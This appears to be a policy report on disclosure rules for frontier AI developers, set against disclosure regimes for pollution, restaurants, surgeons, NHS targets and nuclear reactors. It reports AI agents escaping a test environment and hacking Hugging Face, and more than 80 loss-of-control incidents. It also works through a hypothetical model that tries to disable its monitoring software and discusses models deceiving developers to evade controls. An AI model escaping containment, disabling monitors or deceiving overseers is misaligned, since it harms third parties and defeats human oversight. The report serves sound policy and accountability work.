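The EU has the broadest powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that developers must keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to do so and demand access to source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information, which gives outside scientists an indirect way to seek it. The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and reportedly sent its first binding requests later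 that month.

Anyone living in the EU can ask the Commission for documents under a separate law. The Commission can refuse if release would undermine an investigation or a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Answers to Article 91 requests are likely to fall under both grounds for refusal.

The FTC's authority comes mainly from consumer protection and competition law, so it can investigate whether a safety claim was deceptive but has no general mandate over AI risk. It opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers in 2026. Material that companies must hand over in an investigation of possible violations is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, but the FTC can still publish findings. In 2024 it ordered five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to answer questions about partnerships between AI developers and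 cloud providers, and its staff published a report on those partnerships a year later.

New York's act takes effect in January 2027. Its first version gave the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to the safety protocol on request. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to SB 53 and moved oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

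The attorneys general have power over OpenAI because a nonprofit controls it. When they let the company restructure in 2025, they secured 20 commitments. OpenAI's leaders must meet them regularly, and the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. Another clause lets an attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, which could be very useful if OpenAI's answers are highly technical.

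The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which opposed the restructuring, tried to check all 20 commitments from public information. It could only presume that OpenAI was complying with eight of them, and it found nothing public about how often the meetings take place or what they cover. OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, but had not issued the first one when the group wrote in September 2026.

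### What companies tell people who have no right to ask

In its voluntary questionnaire, the Future of Life Institute also asked whether each company had commissioned independent organisations to test a particular model for dangerous capabilities before release. The July 2025 answers come from OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

xAI said no. This was unflattering, but at least it was clear. Zhipu chose "yes", then wrote that it *intended* to share its model with independent organisations and preferred not to name them. A reader can't tell from this whether any testing had taken place, or ask the testers what they found.

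OpenAI gave a much fuller answer about its o3 model. It named the American and British government institutes and three private testers, and said some had more than two weeks of continuous access. Testers could publish work on the released model without approval, but needed permission to publish details of their pre-release tests. OpenAI also had the final say on what went into its system cards. These answers help a reader judge how independent the published results are, but the institute could not obtain and check the test records.

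### A vetted request, step by step

Researchers have no general right to those records either. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that the EU's AI Act requires developers to assess risks but sets no minimum conditions for outside access, and that British and American proposals on access were not binding. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act now applies to ChatGPT, but it probably would not cover tests of an unreleased model.

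A law could give researchers access to AI safety records by combining Article 40's vetting with the secure workspaces that medical researchers use. It would also need to make developers file an index that lists, for every test result in a system card, the model version, the date, the number of runs and whether the developer still has the transcripts. Developers would have to keep those transcripts for a few years. Researchers could then ask for a specific record without guessing what exists.

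Suppose a developer reports in a system card that a model tried to switch off its monitoring software in 4 of 1,000 test runs. A university team suspects that the developer counted only successful attempts. The team finds the test in the index and asks for the transcripts, the scoring instructions and the rule for discarding failed runs.

An independent public office decides on the request. The team submits a short application that explains its question, method, funding and links to AI companies. The office checks these within twenty working days and sends the developer a binding request. The developer then has fifteen working days to object, either because it does not hold the records or because release would cause a specific harm.

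In this case the developer objects that the transcripts contain the monitor's detection rules, which could help someone evade the monitor, and instructions that make the model a better agent, which rivals would want. Technical staff at the office read the unredacted transcripts to check both claims. They replace the detection rules with neutral labels and remove employees' names. The researchers need the instructions to understand what the model was trying to do, so the staff let them read the instructions but not copy them.

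The team works in a secure online workspace that the office runs. They can search the transcripts and analyse them with their own software, but the office checks anything they want to take out. Two researchers score every run separately and then settle their disagreements. They find 19 attempts, of which 15 failed. The system card's figure of 0.4% was correct for successful attempts, but the model had made nearly five times as many attempts as that.

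The team may publish the new count, its scoring method and paraphrased examples that the office has cleared. The developer sees a draft thirty days before publication and can point out passages that would reveal protected details. The office settles any dispute over those passages. The developer can publish a reply but cannot change the findings. Either side can appeal to a tribunal that can read the unredacted records.

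The developer might also not have the transcripts. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers can ask it not to keep their data, where this is technically possible. If the developer hadn't kept the transcripts, the team would have to ask the testers for them. If nobody had kept them, the office would publish that fact so readers would know they couldn't check the claim.

### Cost, rivals and unrevealing records

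Redacting 1,000 long transcripts would be expensive, so the office could instead choose 200 at random. If the true number of attempts were 4, the sample would contain three or more of them only about 3% of the time. If the true number were 19, it would contain three or more about 75% of the time. A sample would therefore often reveal a serious undercount, and the office could order the full set only when the sample looked wrong. It seems fair to have the developer pay for the redaction, since it chose to publish the claim, and to limit the number of requests per system card.

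Vetting could be a bigger burden than redaction. Under Article 40, applications easily get stuck before a company even receives a request. The office could reduce this problem by approving a team's security arrangements once and reusing that approval for later requests.

Businesses have used the Freedom of Information Act heavily, so any scheme like this risks being used by a developer's rivals. The office can turn away anyone a competitor employs or pays, but it can't be as sure where researchers will work next. *Trust but Verify* had one writer who has since moved to Anthropic and one adviser who has since moved to OpenAI. Such moves are not improper, but they show how small the field is. Researchers who read a developer's protected records could agree not to work on similar systems for a competitor for a year. Some good researchers would refuse, so the rule should apply only to the most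 sensitive records.

It is harder to prevent companies from writing records with outsiders in mind. Employees who expect a university team to read their emails may stop putting doubts in writing, or copy in a lawyer so the company can claim legal privilege. Transcripts are less vulnerable to this because software records them automatically and developers need them to improve their models. A developer could still design easier tests, or run the embarrassing ones informally and leave them out of the system card, and tests the developer never mentioned would not be listed in the index.

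The scheme should therefore cover transcripts, logs and scoring rules, but not internal discussion. This protects frank debate inside the company, but researchers could not learn who objected to a release or why. Such information usually emerges only when someone can compel testimony. For example, Not For Private Gain recounts that the chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally asked for two model releases to be delayed, but the public still doesn't know the reasons.

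## Does publishing defined indicators change behaviour in other fields?

Since 1987, thousands of American factories have had to report how many pounds of each listed toxic chemical they release in a year. Their reported releases fell by nearly half over roughly the next decade. Supporters of mandated disclosure often cite this result, but a reported figure can also improve because a company changes how it counts. Similar doubts apply to published figures on restaurants, surgeons and hospitals, where researchers have tried to separate real improvement from other causes of better figures.

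### Toxic releases

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. A plant in a covered industry must report if it has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees and makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year. The threshold is 10,000 pounds for chemicals it uses in other ways, and much lower for some persistent poisons. The plant reports how many pounds it released into the air, water and land, and how many it sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each plant. The reporting law doesn't limit releases, and it lets plants estimate the amounts they report.

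Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. This is fairly good evidence that publication itself affected companies, since they already knew their own figures.

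However, the reporting rules caused some of the reported decline. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 4,000 of them. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, it no longer has to report, so its releases disappear from the inventory even if they have barely fallen. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts could have come from plants dropping below a reporting threshold.

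Some plants reported less waste because they changed what they counted as waste. Natan and Miller (1998), in *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?*, found that some large reported reductions existed only on paper. For example, a plant could redefine a recycling step as part of its production process and no longer have to report the material as waste. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with readings from EPA monitors, which did not always show declines as large as the ones companies reported.

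These studies don't provide a national estimate of how much of the fall was real. The share of the real fall that was due to disclosure is also hard to estimate, because Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990 and the whole country started reporting at once, which left no comparison group. Total pounds are also a crude measure of danger. A plant that replaces 1,000 pounds of a mild irritant with 100 pounds of a potent carcinogen lowers its total while putting its neighbours at greater risk.

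### Restaurant grades

Los Angeles County began grading restaurants in January 1998, after a television station secretly filmed dirty kitchens. Inspectors already scored restaurants out of 100. Now a score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Cities within the county decided when to make restaurants post their grades, and some did so earlier than others.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used these differences in timing to measure the grades' effect. Hygiene scores rose by about 5%, and customers began to favour restaurants with better grades. They also compared hospital admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and concluded that grading had cut admissions by 20%. For years this was one of the most cited successes of mandated disclosure.

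Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the hospital analysis with more data and could not confirm the result. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California before grading began. Admissions in Los Angeles had therefore been unusually high and would probably have come down anyway. When they applied the same analysis to other southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

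The reanalysis did not overturn the rise in hygiene scores, but the inspectors who assign those scores know how a grade affects a restaurant. Jin and Leslie noticed that scores bunched at 90, the lowest score that earns an A. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. In New York, a restaurant's score on one inspection poorly predicted its score on the next. Diners in either city would therefore have learned little from the grades.

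### Surgeons' death rates

New York's health department began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery in 1990, at first only for hospitals. The newspaper *Newsday* then sued under the state's freedom-of-information law and won the release of figures for individual surgeons.

A raw death rate would be unfair to surgeons who operate on very sick patients, so the department uses *risk adjustment*. It works out from each patient's age, heart function and other illnesses how likely that patient was to die, based on results across the state. It then calculates:

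risk-adjusted rate = (surgeon's actual death rate ÷ expected death rate) × statewide death rate

Suppose 4% of a surgeon's patients die, but the department would have expected 5% given how ill they were. If the statewide rate is 3%, the surgeon's adjusted rate is 4 ÷ 5 × 3, or 2.4%, which is better than the state average even though the raw rate is worse.

*Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994) reported that the risk-adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. But hospitals recorded the risk factors themselves, and every illness they added raised the expected death rate. *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (Green and Wintfeld, 1995) found that the share of bypass patients with recorded chronic lung disease rose from about 7% to 17% in two years. Some of this rise may have come from better record-keeping, but either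 way it lowered surgeons' adjusted death rates.

Surgeons could also turn sick patients away. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for this by comparing elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which had a similar scheme, with those in other states. They studied everyone who had a heart attack, including those who never had surgery, because surgeons' choices about whom to operate on don't affect who has a heart attack.

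They found that after the report cards began, patients who had bypass surgery in the two states were healthier than before, relative to those elsewhere. Sicker heart patients did worse, and costs rose. They concluded that the report cards had harmed patients overall, at least in the first few years. Surgeons' own accounts support part of this. *Public Reporting of Surgical Mortality* (Burack and colleagues, 1999) reports a survey in which 62% of the New York surgeons who replied said they had refused at least one high-risk patient in the past year, mainly because of public reporting.

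Peterson and colleagues (1998) had reached a more favourable view in *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling*. Deaths among elderly bypass patients fell by 33% in New York, compared with 19% nationally, and New Yorkers did not leave the state for surgery more often. But the study covered only people who had the operation, so it can't show what happened to those whom surgeons refused. The Dranove study seems more convincing on the harm to very sick patients, though surgeons may well have improved at the same time.

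### Hospital and ambulance targets in England

In 2001 the government began rating English hospitals from zero to three stars, largely on whether they met targets for waiting times. It named the worst performers, and several of their chief executives lost their jobs. Ambulance services, which were soon rated too, had to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes large improvements in reported performance. Many ambulance services had missed the eight-minute target for years and met it once it counted towards their star ratings. The improvement in hospital waiting times was probably real as well. *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper and colleagues, 2008) found that long waits fell in England relative to Scotland, which had no such ratings.

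But Bevan and Hood also found a lot of gaming. Some ambulance services recorded a large number of arrivals just under eight minutes and very few just over. Inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" their response times. Services also started the clock at different points and classified different shares of emergency calls as life-threatening, from under 10% to more than half. A four-hour limit on waits in emergency departments gave staff a reason to leave patients in ambulances outside until the department could treat them within the limit.

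It isn't clear how much harm this did. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked for side effects of the four-hour limit across English hospitals, such as worse care for patients the target did not cover. They found large reductions in waiting and no evidence of the side effects they tested for. Gaming may have been common enough to distort the figures without cancelling out the benefit to patients.

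### Nuclear reactors: a number that triggers an inspection

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides in advance what it will do when an indicator gets worse. The indicators cover areas such as coolant leaks, backup power, emergency drills and workers' exposure to radiation. The NRC received the first data for all operating reactors on 21 April 2000.

One of them counts unplanned *scrams*, which are rapid shutdowns of a reactor by its automatic systems or its operators. A scram is a safety measure, but it puts stress on the plant, and an accident becomes more likely if other equipment then fails. The NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone* defines the indicator as the number of unplanned scrams over the previous four quarters per 7,000 hours in which the reactor was "critical", meaning that it was sustaining a chain reaction. A typical reactor is critical for about 7,000 hours a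 year. The formula is:

scram rate = (unplanned scrams ÷ critical hours) × 7,000

A reactor with two scrams in 6,000 critical hours has a rate of 2.33 per 7,000 hours (2 ÷ 6,000 × 7,000). The NRC colours this green because the rate is no higher than 3.0. A third scram in those 6,000 hours would raise the rate to 3.5 and turn the indicator white. Three scrams in 8,000 hours would give a rate of 2.63, which is still green.

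The table shows the response each colour would lead to for the reactor with 6,000 critical hours if it had no other problems. The responses come from the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026).

| Colour | Scram rate | Scrams in 6,000 hours | NRC response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3.0 or less | 0 to 2 | Routine inspections |
| White | Above 3.0, up to 6.0 | 3 to 5 | Inspection 95001, which tests the company's explanation of the causes and its plans to fix them |
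| Yellow | Above 6.0, up to 25.0 | 6 to 21 | Inspection 95002, in which the NRC also assesses for itself how far the problem extends |
| Red | Above 25.0 | 22 or more | Inspection 95003, which covers the plant's wider performance and safety culture; the company is expected to meet the commissioners |

When an indicator turns white, the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026) requires the company to find the root cause of the scrams. Inspectors check whether the company missed earlier chances to notice the problem, whether the same fault could exist elsewhere in the plant, and whether the repairs will stop it recurring. They don't have to repeat the company's investigation, but they have to test its reasoning.

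The company can't avoid the inspection by waiting for the scrams to drop out of the four-quarter window. If the indicator returns to green before the plant passes the inspection, the NRC opens a substitute finding of the original colour and keeps it open until the plant passes. More than one yellow result brings the same inspection as a red one. The NRC can also order a reactor to shut down if it loses confidence in the company's ability to run it safely, but that decision is a judgement with no numerical trigger.

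#### Who checks the count

Plants calculate their own indicators, using definitions in a guideline from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. Under the version in NEI (2013), plants submit data by the 21st day after each quarter ends. If a plant finds an error that moves an indicator across a threshold, it should send a correction as soon as practical. When a plant and the NRC disagree about whether an event counts, they can take the question to a joint working group. The NRC posts the approved answers, which become part of the guideline for every plant.

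The NRC's inspectors check that the figures are accurate, and the agency publishes both the data and the colours, except for security indicators. It relies less on fines than it used to, according to its *ROP Framework*, but still uses them for offences such as wilful misreporting. The NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002) calls the collection and submission of indicator data "strictly voluntary", but companies have a good reason to take part, since the NRC uses its own inspections to cover areas for which it has no indicator.

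#### Could the indicator make reactors less safe?

Some industry representatives worried that operators would hesitate to shut down a reactor by hand if doing so worsened the plant's score. The industry proposed a replacement indicator and tested it with the NRC for six months from October 2000. The old and new indicators captured the same eight scrams at the 13 plants in the trial. But when NRC staff applied the new definition to all 92 scrams reported in 2000, they found it would probably have missed 13. A simple clarification of the definition would have captured only six of those.

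The NRC kept the original indicator. It concluded that the replacement would not remove the reason to delay a manual shutdown, but the trial did not test whether operators delay. The trial also exposed a problem with another indicator, for scrams in which the plant loses its normal means of removing heat. Plants had reported neither of the two such events under the existing rules, so the definition had to change.

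The successor to that second indicator, which counts "scrams with complications", still causes disputes. Four of the eight questions that plants had formally raised about indicator definitions since 2022 concerned this one. In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, a paper for the NEI, Riti (2026) argues that the NRC should abolish it, and that it duplicates other work because the NRC already follows up every unplanned scram. If he is right about the follow-up, the ordinary scram indicator is useful mainly because it forces a deeper inspection when scrams become frequent.

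#### Has it made plants safer?

Most American reactors now do well on this system. Davies (2026), in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*, reported that five of the 95 reactors needed extra inspection based on their 2025 results. The NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) points to two decades of improvement in the indicators. But it is difficult to tell how much the indicators contributed, because performance had been improving since the 1980s, before the system existed, and every plant joined at the same time. Their effect on the regulator's actions is much clearer, because the response to each colour is written down.

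The NRC has also used the good results to justify less inspection. It says decades of data show that risks in some areas are very low. In March 2026 the commissioners voted to streamline the system, and the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the total cut in routine inspection hours at 38%, including earlier and proposed changes. Two resident inspectors will remain at each plant. The NRC may be right about the risks, but with fewer inspection hours it will depend more on what the plants report.

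### Do people read what companies disclose?

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011), two American law professors, make the best-known general case against mandated disclosure in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. They criticise the many laws that try to help ordinary people make complicated decisions by giving them more information, such as loan documents, privacy policies and medical consent forms. They argue that such laws work only if legislators choose the right information, companies present it properly, and people read, understand and use it well, and that this rarely happens.

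They also argue that simpler forms won't solve the problem. One short notice may be readable, but people receive too many to study them all. Legislators keep adding more because disclosure costs the government little and offends few people, so it can take the place of rules that would protect people better.

People often overlook disclosures, even when the information could matter to them. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement. Schneider and Epstein (1998), in *Use of Public Performance Reports*, surveyed heart bypass patients in Pennsylvania and found that only 12% had known about the state's report cards before their operation.

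Disclosure can work through a small number of expert readers. A regulator, an insurer or a rival company can pay someone to study figures that no customer would look at. The fall in share prices after the first toxic release reports supports this, because only a few investors needed to read the reports for prices to move. *The Predictive Accuracy of the New York State Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery Report-Card System* (Jha and Epstein, 2006) found that good ratings did not bring surgeons or hospitals more patients. But about a fifth of the surgeons with the worst results stopped practising bypass surgery in the state within two years, compared with about 5% of the others. Hospitals and colleagues may have acted on the published results.

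Publishing figures can prompt improvement even if regulators and managers are the ones who use them. *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) compared Wisconsin hospitals whose results appeared in a public report with hospitals that received their results privately or not at all. Those in the public report did the most to improve in the areas it covered. In a later study, the researchers found little sign that patients had switched hospitals, so managers seem to have cared mainly about their reputation.

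Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism therefore applies strongly to disclosure that depends on individual consumers, and much less to figures meant for a regulator. But publishing an indicator online won't give regulators, investors or professional bodies a reason to study it if they don't already have one.

### What separates success from failure

#### A denominator the company can't easily change

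English ambulance services decided for themselves which calls were life-threatening, so they could improve their response rate by reclassifying the difficult ones. A nuclear company has much less control over its critical hours, since it would be hard to hide whether a reactor was running when the grid operator knows how much electricity the plant supplies. The toxic release figures have no denominator, so a factory can halve its total by closing half its production lines.

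#### Adjustment for difficult cases

Without risk adjustment, New York's surgeons would have had an even stronger reason to refuse sick patients. But no formula captures everything a surgeon can see, so surgeons can still avoid patients who look riskier than their records suggest. One remedy is to measure results for everyone who arrives with a heart attack, including those who don't have surgery. Hospitals would then gain nothing by turning someone down for an operation, but it would be harder to hold individual surgeons responsible.

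#### Checks by someone independent

The energy company Enron published audited accounts until shortly before it collapsed in 2001. Its auditor earned about as much from selling it consulting services as from the audit. Fung and colleagues see the collapse as a failure of America's oldest and most trusted disclosure system. An outside check isn't enough if the checker depends on the company's goodwill. The NRC's inspectors work at the plants every day, but the government employs them.

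#### A reader who knows what to do

In 2002 the US government introduced a colour-coded scale for the threat of terrorism. When it raised the level, people did not know what to do, and Fung and colleagues recount that late-night comedians were soon joking about the scale. The NRC also uses colours, but its staff know which inspection a white or yellow result requires. The restaurant grades were easy to act on too, but it is unclear whether diners became healthier, because the hospital figures are disputed.

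#### A consequence that doesn't reward hiding problems

A bad rating could cost managers in England their jobs, which gave them as much reason to manipulate the figures as to improve. Severe penalties therefore require stronger checks on the figures. A white indicator has milder consequences, because the NRC mainly wants to find the cause and make sure the company fixes it.

The NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) goes further for problems that the agency's inspection programme rates as white. A plant that finds such a problem itself no longer faces the special inspection, though inspectors still review its analysis as part of their routine work. This rewards companies for looking hard for problems, but it also makes it more important to check who found them first.

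## What must frontier AI developers report today?

The main laws on frontier AI, in California, New York and the European Union, require safety policies, test summaries and notices of serious incidents, but leave most of the wording to developers. None requires a figure as precise as a reactor's scram rate. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply with it.

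### Which companies have to report

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the full text of the Californian law, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. It counts as a *large* one if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but only large developers face civil penalties under the law.

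The EU presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer has two weeks to tell the European Commission that it has reached the threshold. The EU doesn't consider revenue, so a start-up that has raised billions but earns little would face the full European duties once it offered a model there, but only the lighter duties in California.

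### What California requires

A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics. They include the capability levels it treats as dangerous, how it protects its models from theft, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages risks from internal use. The developer sets its own capability thresholds. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. It also breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework.

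When a frontier developer releases a model, it must publish a transparency report. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

This duty begins only when a company makes a model available to others. For models used internally, large developers must send risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law doesn't define what the assessments being summarized must contain, so a company could send a summary each quarter without counting how often its models broke instructions.

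A developer must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's form only has to ask for the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, though outsiders would rarely know about one that happened inside a company.

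SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives the state some power over what companies publish voluntarily.

### The three systems compared

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main thresholds | More than 10^26 operations; most duties start above $500 million in revenue | Close to California's | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations; no revenue threshold |
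| What the public sees | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Much the same as in California | Summary of training content; under the code, summaries of the framework and model report where these help to manage risk |
| What only the authority sees | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports and other filings | Full framework and model report; incident reports; technical documentation on request |
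| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | Under the code, 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

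EU rules require developers to tell the regulator far more than American state laws do, though they may require less to be made public. A developer that follows the EU's code of practice sends the Commission a report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It can often publish only a summary of this report. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but it must still comply with the AI Act and show by other means that it does.

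The penalties also differ greatly. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California.

### Why the July attack fell outside SB 53

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI itself announced the attack. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report to the same effect and adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, none of which triggered the law.

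The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts.

1. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if this causes death or bodily injury. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The July agents broke into another company's servers, and press accounts mention no injuries.
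2. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Such a risk means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law lists autonomous cyberattacks among the kinds of conduct that could cause this, so the attack was the right type of event, but press accounts describe no harm on that scale.
3. "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". OpenAI lost control of its agents, but again the law requires an injury.
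4. A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour. The deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The fourth part is the only one that doesn't require anyone to suffer harm, and it is the hardest to apply to what happened in July. The agents were taking part in a security test, but a test of hacking skill isn't necessarily designed to produce deception, so the exception for tests that are may not have applied. It is also debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply got out without its noticing, and the law doesn't explain how much extra risk is "material". The developer is the first to judge these questions. If it honestly decides that an event doesn't qualify, it files no report, and the state may never learn about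 the event.

SB 53's drafters chose to require injury, since the law's whistleblower section defines a critical safety incident more broadly, to include tampering with or theft of model weights that damages property. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of a critical safety incident.

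New York's 72-hour deadline probably wouldn't have helped, because later amendments moved the RAISE Act towards California's definition. The version the legislature passed in 2025 might well have covered the July attack. It included events such as a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of controls, if they gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The European code looks more promising because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, even if no one is injured. However, it is less certain that the code applies to an experimental model in a company's own test, and the report would go to the authorities, not the public.

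### Proposals to close the gap

OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, according to The SF Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). They said they preferred uniform federal rules. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for "potential serious incidents". OpenAI defined these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

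That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, and it doesn't require an injury. But the passage calls for monitoring and doesn't mention reporting the findings. The definition would also exclude an agent that disabled its own monitor without accessing anyone else's systems, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models that evade internal controls. OpenAI's emphasis on models in training is slightly misleading, because SB 53 already provides for reports on internal use, which the state's form has to cover. In July, the harm threshold was probably the bigger obstacle.

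Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed the decision to settle for a narrower law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down. SB 53 was the compromise that followed. On 18 September 2026, Newsom told state agencies to recommend changes, some of which resembled SB 1047. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the recent hacks.

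The result was a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom released on 18 November. State officials wrote it with advice from four outside experts. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several recommendations on disclosure:

- Companies would report more kinds of incident, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical ones.
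- They would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.
- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

Licensed independent organisations would also test models and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes other recommendations that go beyond disclosure: state safety standards, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap the use of AI to design its successors.

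The wider definition matters more than the shorter deadline, since a 48-hour limit would have changed nothing in July if the attack still fell outside the definition. But together they could produce many hurried, uninformative reports. The European code addresses this with an initial notice, then updates, then a final report once the company has resolved the incident. SB 53 lets developers amend a report when they learn more but doesn't require them to.

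None of the recommendations is binding. The legislature would have to pass them, and members can introduce new bills from 7 December.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used two existing, broad laws to sue OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests models, and that it allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second, public nuisance, covers conduct that harms a whole community or a large number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

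#### The 80 incidents

Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the number comes from OpenAI, which informed state lawyers of over 80 occasions when it lost control of its agents while testing them. Not all of these events were necessarily cyberattacks, and some may have been minor. Nobody outside the company and the attorney general's office can check, because there is no public list of their dates, causes and consequences.

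The figure, above 80, is still far higher than the six events that OpenAI wrote up in September. The two counts may cover different periods and kinds of failure, and "losing control" has no agreed definition, but someone who had read only OpenAI's published reports would not have expected so many. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* notes that OpenAI's September framework promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

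#### The dispute over transparency

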